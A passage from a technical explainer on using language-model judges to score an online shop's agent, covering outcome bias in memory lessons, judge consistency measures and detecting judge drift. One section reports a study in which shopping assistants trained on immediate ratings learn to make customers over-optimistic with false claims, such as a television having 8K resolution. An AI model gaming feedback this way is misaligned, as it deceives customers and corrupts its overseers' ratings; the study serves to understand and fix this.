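2. A model read the log and wrote a lesson from it. It used the instructions from ReasoningBank, the memory system described earlier, which has one set for successes and another for failures.
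3. A new session of the same model saw both tools' records, the previous result and one memory note, and chose a tool for the next run. The note could be the lesson, a lesson written from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool.

Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers, and Nakayashiki had published the design and analysis code before collecting any. The models gave no numerical scores. The experiment tested one part of the process, how a result affects the written lesson and, through it, the next decision.

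When the better tool failed by chance, models that read a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases. The rate was 0.4 percent for models that read an irrelevant note and for those that read a lesson written from a success. All the models could see from the records that the better tool was still better.

A failure might put a model off a tool even without a lesson. Nakayashiki therefore compared the effect of a failure, relative to a success, with and without lessons:

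(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The first bracket is the increase when the model reads the lesson written from the reported result, and the second is the increase when it reads an irrelevant note. The 95 percent interval for the difference is 9.7 to 12.6 points.

The lesson had this effect only when models were also told of the failure. When they read the same lesson after the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool in just 0.2 percent of cases. The experiment cannot show whether the lesson's advice changed their choice or whether a second mention of the failure was enough. Testing a note that repeated the failure without giving advice would have distinguished these two explanations.

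In half of the tasks, the record stated that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 in the others. Where the record didn't mention independence, a model could reasonably suspect a continuing fault, although the prompt described both tools as operational. Only the 4.2-point effect is therefore a clear error, because the models in those tasks had been told that a failure had no bearing on the next run.

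The table shows the share of cases in which each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. This share varied widely between models. The last two columns show the results when Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing lessons.

| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Irrelevant note | Lesson, same instructions for every result | Lesson, decision-quality note added |
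|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
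| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the three that never switched may write better lessons, read them more sceptically, or both. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the tool. In another task, Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the other tool within the same run if the first failed. Its next session applied this advice to a new run and started with the worse tool, even though it acknowledged that failures were independent.

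Harmful lessons would be hard to find with a simple filter, such as one that searches for the worse tool's name. Of the lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from these failures, 67 percent named the worse tool, yet Opus never switched to it. None of Grok 4.7's lessons named it, but Grok switched in 10.5 percent of cases. Kimi K3 was swayed by its own lessons even though it ignored the bare order to use the worse tool all 1,024 times.

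Good luck did much less damage than bad luck. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it again in 0.4 percent of cases with the lesson and 0.3 percent with an irrelevant note. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a sign of harm, choosing it in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none without. One possible reason for the difference between good and bad luck is that ReasoningBank's instructions for failures have the model explain why the run failed and suggest a recovery procedure, which presupposes that something needs fixing. The tools' records were also evidence against the worse tool. An agent without such records might be more easily misled by a lucky success, but the experiment did not test this.

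The decision-quality note was an instruction to judge whether the choice was sound given what was known before the result, and to recommend a different action only if it was not. The other change replaced the two sets of instructions with a single set that allowed the model to say nothing needed to change. Both changes reduced the average, but the note clearly helped only three of the six most affected models, while the single set helped five. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

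All the failures in the experiment were temporary. A model that has learned to discount single failures might also be slow to react when a tool really has broken, but Nakayashiki did not test this.

### Telling the judge to set the result aside

An instruction can also target hindsight bias directly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one call, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In separate calls, it learned that the outcome had happened and estimated how likely it would have seemed beforehand. Only one of the two versions of this question included an instruction to set the outcome aside and judge "from the situation alone".

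Without hindsight bias, the estimates should be the same with and without knowledge of the outcome. The table shows how many percentage points they moved. The last column is the sum of two averages that Jhang reports separately.

| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | Not told to |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | −1.9 | +9.0 |
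| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |

With the instruction, no model's estimates rose on average, and most fell slightly, as if the models were overcorrecting. Without it, three models raised their estimates by almost 50 points. Jhang's preregistered tests confirmed that the instruction had an effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and for Gemini at high effort, where it was small. The large differences come from descriptive comparisons.

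Some of those jumps may reflect a different reading of the question. When Jhang disclosed the outcome and simply asked how likely it was, GPT-6.1 Sol always answered 100 percent, which is correct for something that has already happened. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort averaged about 75 percent, perhaps because they still treated the question as a forecast. GPT-6.1 Sol may also have read the question about the past as a question about what had happened. It was one of the three models that never switched tools in Nakayashiki's experiment, so a large shift after learning the outcome does not necessarily mean poor decisions in that experiment.

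For the shop, the wording of a retrospective question can therefore matter more than the choice of judge. "How likely was this parcel to get lost?" is ambiguous once the judge knows the parcel was lost. But Jhang's models estimated probabilities and did not rate stored decisions, so the experiment does not show that the same instruction would remove outcome bias from a quality score. Keeping the result out of the prompt avoids the problem.

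### When the result corrects the judge

Hiding every result would also discard useful evidence. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants trained on customer feedback. Customers who rate the advice before using the product have to guess whether the product will suit them, so an assistant can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic, for example by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

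Their remedy was to simulate the purchase and its consequences before asking for feedback. The assistant's claims may persuade the customer to buy the television, but they cannot change its resolution, so false claims no longer pay. The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, using another language model to play the customer. One version learned from immediate feedback and the other from feedback given after the simulated result. The researchers then had 200 people use one assistant or the other and rate it twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements:

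| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. The two assistants scored almost the same before the result was known and more than a point apart afterward, so ratings given immediately after the conversation would not have shown the difference.

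Seeing the result helped here but did harm in Nakayashiki's experiment because the results contained different information. The television either had 8K resolution or did not, and the assistant could see its specifications, so a disappointed customer usually meant a misleading answer. The tool failures in Nakayashiki's experiment were random. The warehouse's refusal of the headphones is like the television case because it points to a policy that already existed when the agent replied, while the lost parcel is like the tool failures.

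People also revise their ratings of real chatbot answers. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots, and prompted them again when they later opened an email on a similar topic. They re-rated 71 of 182 conversations, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

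Trust fell in 32 of these conversations and rose in 8. Across all the repeat ratings, including unchanged ones, it dropped by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of accuracy and clarity also mostly fell when they changed, but only the shift in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045).

One participant had confidently emailed colleagues a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another cooked from a chatbot's recipe and found the steps confusing and the meal too small. These accounts fit the idea that results expose faults hard to see at first. However, a related email does not prove that the person had acted on the answer. The study also had no second ratings without such an email, so simply looking again might have lowered trust too.

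### Separate scores for the decision and the result

The shop can use results without mistaking luck for skill if it stores two scores. The **decision score** rates the agent's choice given what it knew, or could have looked up, at the time. The **result score** records what happened afterwards. The shop could produce them as follows:

1. Cut the log off at the moment the agent acted, so that later messages do not give away the result.
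2. Have the judge score the decision from the shortened log and the documents available on that date, and save the score.
3. Record the result in a separate field, using a measurement where possible, such as whether the warehouse accepted the return.
4. Show the result to the judge in a second call, and ask only whether it points to a fact that was already true and available when the agent acted.
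5. If it does, check that fact against its source. Then have the judge score the decision again in a new call that includes the fact but not the result. Otherwise, leave the decision score alone.

With the headphones, the refusal leads the judge to the returns policy in step 4, and the decision score falls in step 5. With the lost parcel, there is no such fact to find, so the score stays the same. Here are four possible cases, with decision scores out of 10 and result scores of 0 or 10:

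| Agent's reply | What happened | Decision score | Result score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened headphones can be returned | The warehouse refuses them | 2 | 0 |
| Opened headphones can be returned | A clerk accepts them by mistake | 2 | 10 |
| Opened headphones cannot be returned | The customer leaves a one-star review | 9 | 0 |
| Unopened headphones can be returned | The courier loses the parcel | 9 | 0 |

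If the shop averaged the two scores, the wrong reply a clerk happened to honour would get 6, and the correct refusal would get 4.5. An agent that learned from the average would start promising refunds the shop does not give. Scoring by customer satisfaction alone has the same weakness, since customers dislike correct refusals.

A reply with a high decision score may still be unsafe to reuse. If the shop had changed its policy on 20 November, a reply that was correct on 4 November would keep its decision score of 9 but would now mislead customers. The agent should check old replies against the current policy before copying them.

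None of these studies tested the full procedure. Nakayashiki's decision-quality note comes closest, but its model could see the result while judging the decision. The procedure needs at least one extra judge call per output, so the shop might reserve it for cases where the decision score and the result conflict.

Individual results still matter when the shop adds them up. A failed export counts as one run out of 181 in tool A's record. If A then failed in 8 of its next 20 runs, instead of the 3 expected from its record, chance alone would produce that many failures only about 0.6 percent of the time. The shop should then suspect that the tool has changed and stop giving high scores to the decision to use it.

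## Measuring whether the judge agrees with itself

A drop in a score, like a run of failed exports, means something only by comparison with what chance would produce. Whether the headphones reply's fall from 8 to 7 matters depends on the judge's test-retest agreement, which is how far it gives the same output the same score on a second occasion. The shop can measure this as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of stored replies, such as 300, along with the documents that the judge needs.
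2. Fix the judge's model, prompt and settings. Even wording matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning altered which of two answers the judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases.
3. Have the judge score every reply at least twice, in separate calls that do not show earlier scores. Turn off caching, which could return a saved response to an identical request and make the judge look perfectly consistent.
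4. Keep every result, including responses that the program cannot read. Repeating a call until the scores match would hide the noise.
5. Compare the scores using a measure chosen beforehand.

### Four measures of agreement

The **flip rate** is the share of repeated verdicts on one output that differ from the most common verdict. If an output passes eight times out of ten, its flip rate is 0.2. Two separate runs of the judge will disagree more often than that, 32 percent of the time in this example (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), because either run can give the less common verdict.

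A **rank correlation** compares the order of the outputs in two runs. The usual version, Spearman's, is

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outputs and d is how many places each one moved. The result is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a complete reversal. If the best of four replies drops to third and the next two each move up a place, Σd² is 6 and the correlation is 0.4. If every reply loses two points, the correlation stays at 1, so this measure is no use for checking a pass mark.

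**Cohen's kappa** compares two runs of verdicts such as pass and fail, with the same correction for chance as Mancoridis and Hitzig's consistency score:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs with the same verdict twice, and p_e is the share expected if the two runs were unrelated.

**Krippendorff's alpha** extends this idea to more than two runs, missing scores and numerical scales:

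α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores of the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data. For pass or fail scores, a disagreement counts as 1. For point scores, it is the squared difference, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

For the five replies in the anchoring example, with the history hidden, the average squared difference is 3.2 between a reply's two scores and 4.09 between any two scores. Alpha is therefore 1 − 3.2/4.09, or 0.22. With the history visible, alpha is 0.84.

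| Kind of score | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many verdicts on one output | Flip rate | No correction for chance |
| Pass or fail, two runs | Cohen's kappa | Imprecise when nearly everything passes |
| Points or grades, or more than two runs | Krippendorff's alpha | Low when the outputs are all of similar quality |
| Rankings | Rank correlation | Misses a shift that affects every output |

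### When 84 percent agreement is close to chance

Suppose the judge checks 100 replies twice. It passes 90 of them each time and gives 84 the same verdict twice. Only one set of counts fits these figures:

| | Passes second time | Fails second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes first time | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Fails first time | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the two runs were unrelated, they would still agree on 82 percent of replies, because most replies pass anyway (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore

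(0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

Only two of the ten replies that failed the first time failed again. A shop that re-scores replies to find the bad ones would get a largely different list each time, despite the 84 percent agreement. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If one label makes up 95 percent of the verdicts in each run, unrelated runs agree 90.5 percent of the time, so 90 percent agreement is slightly worse than chance.

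Kappa and alpha can mislead too, because they depend on the outputs as well as the judge. If half of the replies had passed each time, the same 84 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), Jia, Huang and colleagues had language-model judges score agents' logs five times on scales from 0 to 1. The efficiency judge's scores varied slightly less on coding logs (average standard deviation 0.041) than on research logs (0.053). Yet alpha was only 0.62 for the coding logs, compared with 0.93 for the research logs, probably because the coding logs differed less in efficiency. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a reliability statistic of 0.52 that an error-free scorer would also have received on the same responses. The shop should therefore report the raw agreement and the pass rate alongside kappa.

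### Why published results conflict

The largest of these studies found judges highly consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Sixteen of the judges picked the better of two answers and repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature 0, the least random setting. Their test-retest reliability averaged 0.94 on a set of chatbot conversations and 0.91 on a harder set with objectively correct answers.

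*The Coin Flip Judge?* found much less stability. Two OpenAI models compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority. The instability was concentrated in a few questions. The median flip rate was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but each judge's rate exceeded 20 percent on 8 of the 29 questions.

Zhu and Zhang (2026) report the worst figures, in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They wanted to know whether a judge could tell from part of a maths solution whether the answer would be right, but their judges failed the stability requirements they had set in advance. When a judge assessed the same groups of four solutions twice in one session, the median rank correlation was 0.40, against a required 0.90. In a second attempt, they repeated 100 identical requests to rank ten solutions at least a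 day later, and 78 produced exactly the same ranking. That share of exact matches is not a correlation, so it does not show that the rankings were steadier overnight than within a session.

Part of the conflict comes from temperature. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used a temperature of 1, and when it repeated the test at 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a subset of the same chatbot conversations as Norman and colleagues, but at a temperature of 0.6. Their alpha was only 0.27 to 0.56. But their three judges were different models, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

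How close the outputs are in quality matters at least as much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately paired answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. It also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of its flips may reflect position bias. In about 84 percent of Zhu and Zhang's tasks, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong. The judge's estimate of a solution's chance of being right typically moved by only 0.007 on repetition, but the smallest gap between two solutions' estimates was typically less than a billionth, so the order was mostly noise. When Zhu and Zhang later mixed one correct solution with nine wrong ones, repeated runs disagreed about only 19 of 765 pairings of the correct solution with a wrong one.

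How consistent a judge appears also depends on the measure. In Zhu and Zhang's 100 next-day replays, the top-ranked solution was the same 95 times, and 98.6 percent of all pairs of solutions kept their order. An exact match of the whole ranking is a stricter test, because a ranking of ten contains 45 pairs and a single swap prevents a match. Averages are even more stable. *ListQA* (2026) had a judge score about 9,000 items five times for each of three models. Between 86 and 90 percent of items received the same score every time, while each model's average varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shop could therefore have a reliable monthly average but be unable to trust the score of any one reply.

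Most of these studies used test questions. The study closest to re-scoring an agent's own history is *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), which re-scored 312 stored outputs from a loop that repeatedly revised its transcriptions of 39 tables. All three scores matched for 68.6 percent of the outputs. A loop that kept the top-scoring version of each table, choosing the earliest in a tie, would have picked the same version with all three sets of scores for only 64 percent of tables.

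The shop cannot use a noise figure measured on another judge either. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) measured almost five times as much noise in one small open model as in another on the same translations.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A judge can give the same output different scores even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, because the probabilities can vary slightly between runs. Providers process several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If "7" and "8" are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks. When the judge writes its reasons first, one changed word can lead to a different explanation and then a different score.

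Zhu and Zhang tested this on their own server, using software designed to remove the effect of batch size. When the server was quiet, 98.7 percent of well-formed rankings matched, but with eight other streams of requests running, 89.3 percent did. Heavy use alone can therefore cause this instability, though the test doesn't prove that it is the cause at commercial providers. At the four providers they tested, between 74 and 88 percent of rankings matched within a day. One provider reported the same software version identifier throughout, yet only 88 percent of its rankings matched.

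Models also differ in how much a low temperature makes their scores more consistent. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score real answers from a company chatbot, ten times each, a setup close to the shop's. At temperature 0, the variation almost disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Flash but hardly shrank for two Claude models. Scores for completeness varied more than those for relevance or accuracy.

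In Zhu and Zhang's follow-up tests, rankings matched about as often across days (80.0 percent) as within a day (80.5 percent). Over weeks or months, however, the provider may replace the model.

### Repeatable but wrong

A judge that always picks the first of two answers would agree with itself perfectly. Two of the judges tested by Norman and colleagues were highly reliable but showed position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.988. Both saw every pair in both orders, so without position bias they would have chosen the first answer about half the time. Qwen's share differed from 50% by 19 percentage points and Gemini's by 12.5. On the harder questions, Qwen's kappa with the correct answers was 0.29, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

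An early version of Zhu and Zhang's judge answered "A" or "B" to say whether a solution was correct. When they swapped the meanings of the two letters, the ranking of solutions tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. The judge's bias toward one letter affected the ranking, and a test that kept the letters fixed would not have detected this.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay scoring, likewise found judges "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests a judge's consistency first and compares the judge with people only if it passes.

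### Tuning a judge for consistency

Developers can also try to write a prompt that produces less noisy scores. Jia and colleagues automated this with OpenEvolve, a program that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that do best on a chosen target. They chose a low standard deviation across repeated scores. The new prompts often contained more detailed rubrics and explicit scoring criteria. Alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.81 for a judge of agents' plans, and from 0.54 to 0.74 for a judge of their tool use.

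This target does not include accuracy, so tuning for it could produce a judge that is consistent but wrong. A judge that gives everything a 7 has a standard deviation of zero. The rise in alpha suggests that the tuned judges did not do this, because alpha also depends on the differences between outputs. But a judge that scored plans by their length would have a perfect alpha. A more detailed rubric could cause a similar problem by replacing a hard question, such as whether a plan will work, with an easy one, such as whether it has numbered steps. Jia and colleagues compared their original judges with human scorers, but their main results do not include this comparison for the prompts tuned for consistency. The shop should first compare candidate prompts with human labels on replies not used in the tuning, and use consistency only to choose between prompts of similar accuracy.

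Turning off random sampling seems less risky. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on news summaries, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority of three sampled verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, so repeated scoring may be the better use of money.

### Reporting a change in old scores

The shop should measure the judge's noise before it decides what counts as a change. Zhu and Zhang required 99 percent of rankings to match, but none of the four providers they later tested came close. They estimate that a pilot with about 2 percent of their calls would have shown this in advance.

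Suppose version 1 scores the same 300 November replies five times on 5 December, and the averages are 7.02, 6.97, 7.05, 6.94 and 7.02. Their mean is 7.00 and their standard deviation is 0.044. If nothing changes, the average of one more pass should fall within this range about 95 percent of the time:

7.00 ± 2.78 × 0.044 × √(1 + 1/5) = 7.00 ± 0.13

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five passes give only a rough estimate of the spread. If a pass in January averages 6.92, the shop should report no detectable change, but an average of 6.6 would need an explanation. The report should give the range next to the new average so that readers can see how unusual the result is.

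The same caution applies to comparisons between agents. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public-sector work, had its judge score 200 items per task ten times. The 95 percent intervals for the average scores were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so the paper recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

Single replies need a much wider margin. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated scores of one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so two scores of the same answer would usually differ by no more than 1.7 points (1.96 × √2 × 0.6). If the shop's judge is equally noisy, the headphones reply's fall from 8 to 7 is well within the margin, while the fall from 7 to 5 is just outside it. But about 5 percent of unchanged replies will fall outside the margin by chance, or about 500 in a run of 10,000, so the shop should rescore the replies whose scores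 changed most before treating any of those changes as real.

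## Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

If the shop's December replies score lower than its November replies by more than the judge's usual variation, the agent may be writing worse replies, customers may have asked harder questions in December, or the judge may be scoring replies of the same quality lower. The last of these is an example of judge drift, a change over time in how a judge scores unchanged outputs.

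*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found judge drift within a day. The paper tests whether compressing a language model, so that it runs on smaller computers, makes it more likely to endorse stereotypes. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini model, gave each stored answer a label such as "endorse", "reject" or "comply" (going along with a loaded request without asserting the stereotype). A day after the first scoring, both judges relabeled 150 answers, 75 of them originally labeled "endorse". Gemini moved 24 of those 75 out of the category, 17 of them to "comply", and moved none of the other 75 into it. Claude made the same decision about endorsement as before in 95.3 percent of cases.

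Random variation does not explain Gemini's result. Some net movement out of "endorse" was likely, because that label made up 50 percent of the sample, compared with 28 percent of the full set. But an unchanged judge that dropped the label from 24 of 75 answers by chance would also have added it to about 9 of the other 75, since its rate of "endorse" labels across the full set should stay the same.

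The likely cause was the program that sent Ferrara's requests to Gemini, which had updated itself between the two rounds and now added about 520 tokens to the start of each prompt. The effect was large enough to be mistaken for a change in the model under test. Gemini had labelled the uncompressed model's answers before Ferrara locked the program to one version, and it labelled a new set of answers from a mildly compressed model afterwards. By Gemini's labels, the compressed model's endorsement rate was 7.0 points below the uncompressed model's for the new answers, but only 0.4 points below for the original ones. Claude's labels showed a difference of about one point or less both times.

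### What changes a judge

The most obvious cause of drift is a new model version, which a provider may introduce without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of a set of chatbot answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of five criteria and hardly changed on the fifth. A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored research proposals more strictly than GPT-5.4, while Qwen 3.6 scored them more leniently than Qwen 3.5.

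A new prompt can change scores more than a new model can. Li told Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when either of two could apply. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and up to 0.23 for summaries.

A score history that records the judge's model and prompt would reveal both changes, provided the model's name changes with its version. It would not have revealed the update in Ferrara's case unless it also recorded the version of the program that sent the requests, or the number of tokens in each request.

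Training can also change a judge. When one model is both agent and judge, each round of training changes both at once, so we cannot separate the two effects by date. Even when the judge is a separate model, a change in the judge can lead to a change in the agent. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes how an agent that adapts to a judge's scores picks up the judge's preferences. If the judge starts to favour long replies in December, the agent may actually be writing longer ones by January.

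### A running test with a reference set

Old outputs can help to separate these explanations, because nothing the agent does now can alter them. A reference set is a fixed collection of outputs with fixed human labels, which the current judge re-scores regularly. Li's method combines one with a running test and a rule for naming the cause:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside the reference set, which had 200 outputs in Li's main experiments. Put the human labels and the judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and have the judge score the whole set.
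2. After every five new outputs from the agent, have the current judge re-score one reference output, chosen at random.
3. Convert the gap between judge and label into a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that they agree: g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2. The average of g in the first scoring is the baseline, g₀.
4. Start a stake at 1 and multiply it by 1 + λ(g₀ − g) after each re-scoring, so that it tends to grow if the judge has become stricter. A second stake uses g − g₀ and tends to grow if the judge has become more lenient. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier results.
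5. Raise a judge alarm if any stake reaches a set limit. Five scoring criteria give ten stakes, and Li's limit is then 100.
6. Meanwhile, monitor the scores of the agent's new outputs and raise a system alarm if they fall too far.

The verdict is "none" if neither alarm sounds. It is "judge" if the judge alarm sounds alone, before the system alarm, or within a waiting period of W outputs after the system alarm. It is "system" if the system alarm sounds and the waiting period ends without a judge alarm. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, which may set off the system alarm first.

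An ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm carries that risk for a single check. A team that repeats the test after every new score gives it hundreds of chances to be wrong. The stakes avoid this problem because they are fair bets for as long as the judge stays the same. The average of g is then g₀, so the expected multiplier is

E[1 + λ(g₀ − g)] = 1 + λ(g₀ − g₀) = 1

No choice of λ gives an expected profit. Let p be the chance that a stake ever reaches 100. A gambler who stopped playing at that moment would have at least 100p on average. A fair game that starts with 1 cannot pay more than 1 on average, so p is at most 1 in 100. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole run, so a team can check the stakes after each score and stop at any time. With ten stakes, the chance that an unchanged judge ever sets off the alarm is at most 10 percent. The earlier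 test for edited instructions also multiplies a stake and relies on the same principle.

The test takes time to accumulate evidence. If a judge becomes stricter by 0.15, g falls by 0.075. With λ = 1 and no random variation, the stake would grow by 7.5 percent per re-scoring and pass 100 after 64 re-scorings. In Li's simulations with the stricter prompt, the judge alarm for chatbot answers took a median of 370 new outputs, or 74 re-scorings, to go off.

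### How often the verdicts were right

Li collected one score per output from each version of the judge and then simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, with any change taking effect after the first 300. The re-scoring was therefore a replay of saved scores. The table shows how often the rule gave the intended verdict, using 200 reference outputs and re-scoring one for every five new outputs:

| What changed | Intended verdict | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
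|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's model | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge's prompt, W = 50 | Judge | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Judge's prompt, W = 300 | Judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Agent only | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The usual alternative, a rolling test, compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5 percent level after every new score. It raised false alarms on 75 percent of the unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67 percent of the unchanged streams of summaries. Li's judge alarm raised false alarms on 3 percent of each.

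The perfect result for the new model should count for less, because that model was more lenient and the system monitor responds only to falling scores, so the rule had no chance to blame the agent. The stricter prompt was the harder test. In half of its 120 runs the agent had also become worse, and Li still counted "judge" as correct, because a changed judge makes the system alarm unreliable. A verdict of "judge" therefore doesn't rule out a worse agent, and the shop would have to correct the judge and then check the agent again.

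A small reference set can make the verdict wrong as well as late. With 50 reference outputs and one re-scoring for every 20 new outputs, the method detected the new judge model in only 4 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the system alarm usually sounded long before the judge alarm, and the rule attributed the change to the agent in 48 of 60 runs. Re-scoring one reference output for every five new ones prevented all of these errors. It required a fifth as many scoring calls as having the main judge score every new output.

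The 10 percent limit on false alarms also depends on an accurate baseline. In the simulations an unchanged judge always repeated its saved score, so the baseline was exact. A live judge's scores vary from one pass to the next, so the shop should average several passes over the reference set before it starts the test.

### Subtracting the judge's shift

Suppose the shop's judge uses a five-point scale. The average for the agent's new replies falls from 3.5 in November to 3.4 in December, while the average for the reference set falls from 3.6 to 3.3:

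| | November | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's new replies | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| Reference set | 3.6 | 3.3 | −0.3 |

The reference replies are the same in both months, so their fall estimates how much stricter the judge has become. Subtracting it gives

change in the agent = (3.4 − 3.5) − (3.3 − 3.6) = +0.2

December's replies would have averaged about 3.7 under November's judge. The agent seems to have improved although its score fell.

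The correction adds uncertainty of its own. Say the shop scores 400 new replies each month, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and has 200 reference replies whose individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the corrected change is

√(1²/400 + 1²/400 + 0.8²/200) = 0.09

The 95 percent interval then runs from 0.02 to 0.38, so an improvement is likely but may be tiny. With only 50 reference replies, the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.46, and the shop could not rule out a small decline.

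Subtraction also assumes that the judge has shifted by the same amount on the agent's replies as on the reference set. Suppose half of the reference replies concern refunds and half concern deliveries, and the judge has become 0.6 points stricter on refunds but hasn't changed on deliveries. The reference set falls by 0.3, as before, but the right correction depends on what the agent writes about:

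| Refunds among the agent's replies | Judge's shift on those replies | True change in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| 50% | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| 80% | −0.48 | +0.38 |

The shop can fix this by measuring the shift separately for each type of reply and weighting the results by the agent's mix of reply types. If that mix changes between months, the shop should also compare the agent's refund replies only with earlier refund replies, and do the same for delivery replies.

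Another method needs no reference set. The shop can have December's judge re-score a random sample of November's replies on the same day it scores December's. If the old replies now average 3.2 and the new ones 3.4, the agent has improved by 0.2 under a single judge. Ferrara did this with samples of 150 stored answers. For one uncompressed model, Gemini's endorsement rate was 12.5 percent at the first scoring and 8.5 percent in the same-day batch. A slightly compressed version scored 11.2 percent in that batch, which looked better than the original's old figure but worse than its new one, although the same-day difference was small enough to be chance. The sample matches the agent's real work and needs no human labels, but without labels it cannot show which version of the judge is more accurate.

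### When one correction does not fit every output

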